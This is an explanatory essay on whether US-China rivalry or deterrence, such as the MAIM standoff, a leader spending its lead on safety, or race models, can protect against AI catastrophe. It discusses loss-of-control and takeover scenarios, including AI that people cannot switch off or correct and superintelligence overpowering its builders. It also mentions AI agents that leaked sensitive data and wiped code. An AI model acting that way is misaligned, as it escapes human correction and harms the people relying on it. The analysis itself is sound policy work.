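# Can rivalry or deterrence between states protect humanity from advanced AI?

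## What would it mean for rivalry or deterrence to protect people from AI?

The United States and China lead the world in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each worries about what the other will do with it. Most proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe rely on rules, such as safety standards for companies, national laws and treaties. Some strategists doubt that rules can prevent one. They argue that states' fear of one another will restrain AI better than any agreement, because governments are more likely to break a promise than to ignore a threat.

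The best-known case for this view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It argues that a state that alone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, will either lose control of it or keep control and overpower everyone else. Its rivals could accept neither outcome, so they will sabotage the project before it is complete. Every government can foresee this, so each should be deterred from trying. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and says it brings stability "without lengthy treaty negotiations". It treats a voluntary halt as hopeless because militaries want the capabilities a halt would forbid and neither side can yet check whether the other is working in secret. It leaves room for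 agreements, including formal understandings against fortifying data centers, but expects a treaty to fail unless it is backed by force.

The claim has two versions, and they need separate evidence. In the first, competition alone protects people. Several states build AI to strengthen themselves, and their strengths offset each other without anyone planning it. Some supporters add that the front-runner has time to be careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces this idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to get safety right. The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives another reason to welcome competition. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she argues that a fast,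 open race may be safer than a slow, murky one, because governments miscalculate when they cannot tell what their rivals have.

The other version is a deliberate deterrence arrangement, which requires much more of governments. They have to decide which projects they will not tolerate, tell their rivals, watch for those projects, and keep the means of stopping them ready. A race can run for years without any of this. Hendrycks and colleagues blur the distinction somewhat by describing MAIM as the condition that already exists by default, then listing many things states would have to do to maintain it.

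### Four harms

Whether either version protects people depends on the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues name three sources of danger: rival states, rogue actors and AI systems that escape control. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race between states: a rival pulling ahead, loss of control and war. The first two are also on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, so there are four harms in all.

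- **Domination by one state.** One government gains so much from AI that it can impose its will on all the others. The outcome could be permanent, since AI surveillance might keep a totalitarian regime in power with no prospect of anyone unseating it. The danger does not depend on which country wins: an American monopoly, as Rendall and colleagues point out, could also empower a dictator at home.
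- **War between states.** The cause could be fear of falling behind, a misread cyberattack, or a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.
- **Misuse by small groups.** Terrorists or criminals use AI to make a pathogen or to attack a power grid. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The worry is a similar group with expert help on call.
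- **Loss of control.** AI acts against human wishes in ways people can no longer correct. This could happen gradually, as armies and economies come to depend on systems they cannot switch off. It could also happen because someone releases a dangerous system on purpose, or because automated AI research outruns its safeguards.

Experts disagree about which of these deserves the most attention. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI is unlikely to give one state a sudden military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. He expects the worst effects on national security to come from small groups with access to weapons of mass destruction and new propaganda tools. He says he has no considered view on AI as an independent threat. If Fearon is right, a scheme that mainly stops states from dominating each other guards against one of the less likely harms.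 Fearon also doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence in advance. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

### The basic ideas

Most of the terms in the argument over AI come from the study of war. A *balance of power* exists when no state is strong enough to dominate the others. Before nuclear weapons, it depended on soldiers, factories and allies. A country like North Korea, with 2 percent of China's population, would then have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power backed it.

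States that try to preserve a balance can still make each other less safe. In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which arms in response. For example, the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defenses, and Russian worries about the American shield appear to have encouraged work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses cannot stop.

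A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead so large that no rival or coalition could resist the state that holds it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They worry most that a state could gain such a lead through an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. In their example, one AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, so 10,000 copies do the work of a million human researchers. Even if all this labor speeds up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development fits into one year. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and sceptics such as Fearon answer that even a brilliant idea for a weapon changes nothing on a battlefield until a state has procured and manufactured the weapon and trained its military to use it.

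Fear of a lead like that can tempt a government into a *preventive attack*, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger rather than to counter an imminent assault. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

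Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. *Deterrence by denial* makes the action likely to fail, and *deterrence by punishment* threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds. A government that fears an attack on its AI data centers can harden or hide them (denial) or promise to retaliate (punishment). Karl Mueller, who sets out these options in Kreps and colleagues, adds rewards for restraint, such as sharing technology. He also sees a weakness in punishment, which is that a government cannot retaliate against an unknown attacker. Everyone would know who launched a large missile strike, but a government may never learn who corrupted its software.

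*Mutual assured destruction* (MAD) is punishment at its most extreme: two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after absorbing a first blow. It depends on a *secure second strike*, meaning enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack, for instance on submarines or mobile launchers. Once a state has this, the size of its arsenal matters much less. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and still cannot safely invade it. Fearon argues that AI could undo MAD in only two ways, by enabling a first strike that destroys practically every enemy weapon or by providing a nearly perfect defense. He considers both unlikely. A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to succeed at once, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. But his argument only covers what AI can actually do. As Mueller also points out, a government that falsely believes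 a rival is about to gain a disarming strike could still launch a preventive attack.

### The United States and China in December 2026

American companies have the strongest public models. The best evidence on how far China trails concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares scores on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads in open-weight models.

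Other measurements give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. The lag is longer on cyber skills, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts China's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The gap also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

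The American lead is short, between three and ten months depending on who measures what. These figures cover only released models. Laboratories in both countries may have stronger private models, as Raschka cautions for labs in general, and those would matter most in a bid for superintelligence. The lead could also grow. If an intelligence recursion sped up research tenfold, a country that entered it three months early would make two and a half years of progress at the old pace before its rival began.

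Since October 2022, Washington has tried to preserve the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. It relaxed the rules on January 15, 2026, when the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing applications case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. On May 31 it tightened the rules again, or at least clarified them. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need licenses wherever they operate, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

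A larger change took effect on November 19, restricting Chinese companies' remote use of American chips through data centers in other countries. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of chip power, and linked data centers count as one. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licenses, with an exception for qualifying American companies. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license. The rule is interim and open to public comment until January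 19, 2027.

BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, called the United States the global leader in "super intelligence technology" in its announcement. The US government now uses that term for AI of every kind, so the phrase isn't evidence that anyone has built superintelligence in the strategists' sense. The controls slow one competitor but don't limit what American companies may build or how fast they build it.

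It is uncertain whether China is racing toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, writing a month before the November rule, saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public conduct to suggest that it was racing. They took the H200 decision as a sign that the United States was not racing consistently either. The November rule weakens that evidence about the United States. It also fits their warning about a security dilemma, in which China starts to race because it has concluded that the United States already is.

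### What a main protection would require

Deterrence could lower some risks from AI and still be the wrong thing to rely on. To be the main protection, it would have to guard against the worst harms, work without depending on luck, and last as long as the danger does.

The gravest harms are those from which people could not recover, and each of the four can take that form: a permanent tyranny, a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, or an AI that nobody can switch off. Rivalry or deterrence does not protect people if it prevents one of these by making another more likely, for example if a threat stops a bid for domination but starts a nuclear war.

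Luck is harder to judge, because a lucky success looks just like a reliable one. Suppose an arrangement has a 1 percent chance of failing catastrophically each year. Its chance of failing at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, so even an arrangement this dangerous would more likely than not last 50 years without failing. Rendall and colleagues think the absence of nuclear war has led governments to behave as if deterrence will succeed forever. They call its eventual failure a statistical near-certainty, which is true only if the yearly risk does not keep shrinking toward zero. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a stricter standard from the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million before the first atomic test. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of losing control above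 10 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend their standoff to last for decades. They expect states to use the time to develop inspections and other ways to check that others keep their commitments, known as *verification*, so that AI development can go ahead more safely. But the danger may last longer than the conditions that make sabotage possible. Today the most advanced AI needs huge data centers, which rivals can find and threaten. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, and then there may be no single project for a rival to sabotage.

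## How could competition between states keep AI in check?

People who trust competition see the spread of powerful AI as a protection in itself, even though it would make sabotage harder, because no state can dictate to rivals with similar AI. They also expect rivalry to make governments careful, give the leader in AI time for safety work, shorten a dangerous transition and reward the countries with the fewest accidents. But some of these effects need opposite conditions, so achieving one might rule out another.

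### Rivals catch up quickly

A monopoly on advanced AI would be hard to keep. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI observe in *AI and International Security* that only a few countries produce the leading models, but many groups are close behind. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, expects other states to stay close even if the United States keeps its lead, because the top companies are far from ready to stop skilled government hackers from stealing their work.

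A state might not need to steal much to catch up with a rival in AI. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to superintelligence. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of those essays, he estimates that within a few years better algorithms could give Western labs as much of an advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. Yet he thinks someone could explain the essential ones in a one-hour call. A government that stole a trained AI system that could do AI research would not have to train its own. Aschenbrenner means this as a warning to Americans, but it is also a reason to doubt that any country could keep superintelligence to itself.

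Rivals can also rediscover a secret without stealing it. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but outside researchers discovered it independently a few years later. Pruet and colleagues think that capable AI could expose many more technological secrets this way.

Short leads would mainly reduce the danger that one state will dominate the others. They might also make war less likely, depending on whether the benefits of AI arrive gradually or abruptly. Pruet and colleagues imagine a country that is permanently behind and must choose between attacking the leader's AI program and waiting. If AI improves gradually, the country loses by attacking and can tolerate the results of waiting. If the leader is about to make an abrupt jump, attacking may seem less harmful than waiting.

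An abrupt jump would also make a short lead much less reassuring. Aschenbrenner thinks that a head start of a few months in an intelligence recursion might let a state shut down a rival's military by hacking. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, a leading American AI company, also fears in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the leader could pull far ahead of its rivals in this way. Theft would not fully close such a gap, because a follower still needs computing power to adapt and run what it has stolen. American export controls restrict access to that computing power, so Washington is trying to lengthen the lead that fast followers are supposed to shorten.

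Even if the balance holds, Amodei points out that the world could end up like the one in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. No power could conquer the others, but each would repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to help them resist. The weak security that lets China catch up could also let North Korea or a terrorist group obtain the same systems, which would make misuse more likely.

A balance of power between states also does not stop humans from losing power to AI. If the United States and China each handed half of their military decisions to AI systems, neither would gain an advantage over the other, but people in both countries would have less control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push governments in this direction. An army without AI would be outmatched, so no government could safely withdraw the technology alone, and handing over each further decision would look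 sensible because it saved time or money. Closely matched rivals would find this pressure hardest to resist.

### Governments fear losing control

Even a ruler who cares nothing for humanity has a reason to avoid building an AI that nobody can control, because it would end the ruler's power too. Aschenbrenner concedes that China's leaders might decide AI threatens the Communist Party and regulate it heavily, though he would not count on this. Governments also have a selfish reason to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. If governments act on these interests, the risks of both loss of control and misuse should fall.

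Game theory can show how strong the fear has to be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to race toward superintelligence or pause for safety. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

A simplified version with two equally capable states shows the trade-off. Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state has an 85% chance of winning safely and a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is therefore the better choice unless C is greater than about 2.3, meaning that leaders think losing control is more than twice as bad as winning is good.

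Even then, fear alone may not be enough to make a state pause. In this simple game, a state that pauses while its rival races loses the race and still faces the same 15 percent risk, so it does better to race. Each side will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In the full model, a state can do better to pause even while its rival races if the potential harm is great enough. But Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the two sides are nearly level, because cutting corners can then decide who wins. The short leads that prevent a monopoly therefore also weaken the incentive to be cautious.

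These calculations depend on how bad leaders think each outcome would be. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. A leader who considers defeat as bad as catastrophe has a C of zero and always races. Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which ran that poll and campaigns for a prohibition, although a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. Polls are weak evidence of what officials would do in a crisis, particularly in China, where the public has little say.

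Self-interest also protects poorly against a gradual loss of control. A government can fear a sudden takeover and still approve every small step that gives AI more authority, because no single step seems decisive.

### A leader spends part of its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner does not expect rivals to restrain themselves and, like Hendrycks and colleagues, doubts that a safety treaty would hold. He instead proposes that a US-led alliance of democracies stay far enough ahead to slow down without being overtaken. The alliance could pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence recursion, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer. He calls this "cashing in" parts of the lead, and says that whether it is possible could depend on whether the lead is two years or two months.

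Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not interfere in their affairs. Aschenbrenner models this on nuclear policy. The United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology as part of a bargain to limit the spread of weapons, which it backed with military power. His plan is meant to reduce the risk of losing control of AI by gaining time, and the risk of misuse by limiting who has the technology. It would also prevent domination by an authoritarian state.

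Amodei proposed something similar in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the passage quoted by *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, democracies would gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported their coalition. His later essays put more weight on denying chips to China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI probably falls within those years. He argues that withholding chips would give democracies time to build AI more carefully.

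By June 2026, Amodei had turned the idea into a program in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members of the coalition would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other. They would make membership so attractive that the whole world might eventually join. He also calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for governments to have the power to block unsafe ones, rather than relying on rivalry to make companies careful. His company, Anthropic, would be among those building AI for such a coalition, so he has a commercial interest in the plan as well as a strategic one.

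The plan depends on having a large lead. Current estimates of three to ten months fall between Aschenbrenner's two cases, and a six-month pause would take up most of the lead or exceed it. Fast following and espionage, which are supposed to prevent a monopoly, would shrink it further. Aschenbrenner accepts this, which is why he wants American labs to tighten their security urgently. It is hard to see how a lead could be both too short for domination and long enough for caution, especially if a few months could be decisive.

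Extra time also helps only if the leader knows how to use it. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that current methods do not produce AI that does what its operators intend, and that learning to fix this would normally take a lot of trial and error, which superintelligence does not allow. If that is right, six months may help very little, whoever is ahead. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if a well-resourced team can solve safety in months or perhaps a couple of years, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

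The negotiation is no easier. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the 20 to 30 years of military technology that separated the American-led coalition from Iraq in the Gulf War. The coalition lost 292 people in that war, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He even expects such a lead to overcome nuclear deterrence, though many dispute this. But if the advantage were that large, China would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country it could no longer resist, so it would have a strong reason to act before that point. Aschenbrenner hopes that an early offer would prevent last-ditch sabotage, but admits that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous" while the outcome was still undecided.

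If the plan succeeded, people everywhere would depend on the winner's restraint. Amodei supports arming democracies with AI but worries that a handful of officials could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He wants strict limits on what democratic governments may do with AI at home. The physicist Tegmark goes further, arguing in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against America's security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

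### Faster progress ends a dangerous uncertainty

Sarah Kreps is more worried about the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) than about its arrival. AGI means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. In her chapter of Kreps and colleagues, she compares the years before AGI, when governments can only guess at each other's progress, to the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A longer period of uncertainty creates more chances for a fatal mistake.

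Speed would shorten this period, and Kreps expects AGI to be useful once it arrives. Leaders could use it to estimate how a rival would respond to a blockade, or how sanctions would affect their own economies. She thinks rivals who received similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other in a crisis. She proposes that governments and companies build their own systems, rather than share one under the United Nations, and voluntarily adopt common methods for testing them and presenting the results. The danger that these forecasts and common methods would reduce is war between states.

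One assumption behind the argument is that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long dangerous period to shorten. In the same volume, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the dangerous period is already short, and further acceleration would shorten it only slightly while leaving less time for safety work.

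The other assumption is that rivals can see each other's progress, for example through published test results or the size of training runs. Kreps acknowledges that code is easier to hide than missiles and that a government that discloses its work may fall behind one that does not. She suggests gradual steps such as tracking computing power and energy use. These might well reduce miscalculation, but they would do so however fast AI is developed, so her case supports openness much better than it supports haste. Racing governments also have more to hide, and Pruet and colleagues warn that AI may make important discoveries inside a small data center with almost no outward sign.

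Kreps also considers that AI advisers may mislead the leaders who use them. Governments that share a system could all adopt the same mistaken assumption, and a small error could grow through a chain of decisions. She answers that militaries should test the systems early and agree on what to do when the systems fail. This advice is sensible, but militaries in a fast race would have little time to follow it.

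### Careful states win the long contest

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) thinks that governments misunderstand what winning means. He adopts a distinction between a sprint to build advanced AI and the marathon that follows, in which countries put it to use. Benefits accumulate during the marathon, but so does harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, and what counts in the long run is the benefit minus the harm. Jackson expects accidents to be normal, as the sociologist Charles Perrow found them to be in other complex, tightly connected systems. AI agents have already leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code.

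A country that loses the race to develop AI could therefore still gain more in the long run by managing risks better. Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5 percent lower than the winner's. How much that matters depends on how costly AI accidents are. Suppose AI brings the winner benefits of 100 a year and costs of 90, so it gains 10 a year. A runner-up that starts two years later with costs 5 percent lower gains 14.5 a year, and its total gains pass the winner's about six and a half years after the winner began. If the winner's costs are only 10 a year, the same 5 percent advantage is worth 0.5 a year, and catching up takes about 360 years.

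Safety gives a state a large competitive advantage if AI does nearly as much harm as good, but only a small one if accidents cause little damage. Governments appear to expect the latter. Jackson finds that the American AI Action Plan of 2025 treats fast development and deployment as the main source of national advantage. China's latest five-year plan includes a system for managing AI risks but does not present it as a way to get ahead.

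Where it works, this incentive should reduce the damage from misuse and from accidents that a country can survive, including some failures of control. It protects less against the gravest harms, because a runner-up cannot overtake a winner that has already used its lead to dominate everyone else, and no country benefits from good risk management after an AI has escaped all human control. Jackson leaves extinction out of his four scenarios, and in the worst of them the winner might ruin everyone else along with itself.

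The sprint also creates pressure to be careless in the marathon. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on advanced AI and will have to repay investors. Jackson notes that if rivals are likely to catch up soon, the winner of the sprint may need to collect as much net benefit as it can before its monopoly ends. He sees this as a reason to invest in resilience, but a company or government in debt might just as easily deploy first and deal with the damage later.

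### The hands-off position

Some people want governments to leave AI alone and let the fastest builders win. In *How we can win the future of AI*, the business writer Gable (2025) describes the choice as "Move fast—or fall behind" and says that AI "isn't something to fear—it's something to build", though she also calls for responsible use. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted by Roussel and colleagues). It pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

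Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more complete version, which they call the "Move Fast and Break Things" strategy. Its supporters oppose any government requirements for AI companies, including tests of whether a model could help make weapons. They would sell chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries, because they fear that export controls would concentrate power and make a world government possible. They also want American companies to keep releasing the weights of advanced models, and argue that this is safe because AI helps defenders more than attackers.

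The worry about concentrated power is reasonable, because reserving the best AI for a few governments or companies makes it easier for whoever controls it to dominate others. Wide access is a safeguard against that. But selling chips to China fits poorly with the aim of staying ahead of it. Some defenders of these sales reply that America wins by spreading its technology around the world. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The comparison holds only if advanced AI is as dangerous as a weapon, which the hands-off camp denies.

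So the dispute depends largely on whether AI favors defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they dismiss the hands-off strategy as neither credible nor coherent. Amodei is more hopeful about cyberattacks, because he thinks investment might let defenders keep up. He sees biology as much harder, because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to detect it and organize vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people before it reaches them.

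## Does racing make dangerous AI more likely?

Competition protects people from dangerous AI only if the competitors stay careful while they compete. Care takes time, and a rival can use that time to catch up. Several researchers have modeled this trade-off mathematically, and they mostly agree that racing makes a disaster more likely. They disagree about whether rivals can avoid racing, and the answer depends largely on how bad the competitors think a disaster would be compared with losing the race.

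### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later work most often builds on. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

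Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win only by choosing a level just below s − D, which is then roughly its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s. The other team does better by overtaking the leader if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which means s is greater than D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as D/e, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the other team a reason to cut its precautions and win.

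With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e falls to 0.5, the safety level doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60 percent. At e = 0.2, the leader chooses complete safety. A longer lead also lowers the risk, to 50 percent with a lead of 0.5 and e = 1.

These figures are for a known lead. Armstrong and colleagues also average over the leads that could arise when each team's skill is random. If skill can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and e = 1, their formula gives a 67 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 83 percent with five. The danger shrinks if skill varies more widely, because skimping on safety then does less to help a team win.

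These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster, that cutting precautions always makes a team faster, and that someone will build the AI. Each team also chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. The model finds that teams take more risks when they are closely matched and when they hate losing, and these findings are more believable than the percentages.

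Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. In the two-team example, ignorance lowers the average risk from two-thirds to one half, because no leader can see that a rival is close behind. This result seems to contradict Kreps, who expects rivals to be safer when they can see each other's progress.

### When does racing pay?

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask whether two countries would choose to race. In their model, each country picks either a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country is certain to develop AGI first and receives a benefit A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops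 to x, which is less than half. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which represents harms such as misuse, war between great powers or an uncontrolled AI.

A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and pays c. If the gain is larger than c, it does better to accelerate whatever its rival does. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the gain is 16. The outcome then depends on whether c is above or below 16:

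| Choices | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 46 for that country, 14 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

When c is 10, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by accelerating, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. When c is 30, they are in a *coordination game*, in which neither wants to accelerate unless the other does. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, depending on which one the countries expect.

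Several things could move countries out of the dilemma. They could come to believe that racing is more dangerous, which raises c. They could share the benefits of AGI, which brings B closer to A. Or they could find that acceleration helps them less than they thought, which raises x. Even in the coordination game, each country needs a way to check on its rival, because it will accelerate if it expects the other to.

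Abraham and colleagues then let the countries compete over many rounds, earning returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Restraint becomes possible if it earns more than racing in the meantime, but the closer AGI seems, the larger that advantage must be. In the example with c = 10, assuming each country picks one pace and sticks to it, restraint needs to earn only 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round. If the chance is 50 percent, it needs to earn 6 more. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI is near, which is also when carelessness would do the most damage.

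The report lists many simplifications. In its model, both countries see the same risks, although in reality one government may fear an uncontrolled AI while the other thinks the fear is exaggerated. The cost c is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that joins a race adds no danger. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, staying out could be the better choice even when a rival is racing, as it can be in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Being first is also worth less if the country that comes second can learn from the winner's mistakes.

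*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a bleaker model, in which competing states do only the bare minimum of work on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. But the model defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, which leaves out the possibility of a catastrophe. States that care only about their relative power will neglect safety, so the result is weak evidence of how governments that also fear losing control would act.

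Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two companies that can change speed at any time, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. There is no risk while the best AI stays within the limits of that knowledge, but a company that goes beyond them exposes both companies to a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and they can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels, either can happen.

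So rivals can restrain themselves without a treaty or a regulator, but they may tolerate a lot of danger first. Suppose the risk of disaster is constant once AI outruns safety, full-speed development raises both companies' profits by 10 percent a year, and safety advances half as fast as AI can. The paper's formulas then imply that racing together is worth more to both companies than pacing together until the risk exceeds 5 percent a year. They would therefore accept a risk of 4 percent a year, which makes a disaster within 20 years more likely than not. These companies count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that they would hold back sooner if they cared about the harm to everyone else.

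Openness about AI progress should help rivals who are trying to restrain each other, but it could make a race more dangerous if neither side is willing to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to maintain when companies can hide their newest systems, because a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, nobody can respond, so learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners on safety.

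### The Manhattan trap

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence sometimes compare it to the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar program for AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a race would defeat its own purpose. They reason from its supporters' main assumptions, which are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

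Rivals would therefore have a reason to attack before the project was finished. They might instead keep up by stealing the technology, but then the race would not have produced a lead.

Superintelligence built in a race would also be unusually hard to control. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because other states could keep pace with gradual progress. After such a jump, methods that controlled weaker systems might no longer work, and there would be little time to invent new ones. The power that makes superintelligence worth racing for would make losing control of it dangerous, because an AI that could overwhelm the armies of great powers could also overwhelm the state that built it.

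Even a state that kept control of its AI might lose its democracy. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A secret, hurried project would leave the public little chance to prevent one.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. This is the same as the coordination game in the RAND report. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, one gets 2 and the other gets 0. The argument requires the 2 to go to the state that races, but the paper's table, read in the usual way, gives it to the state that holds back. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did.

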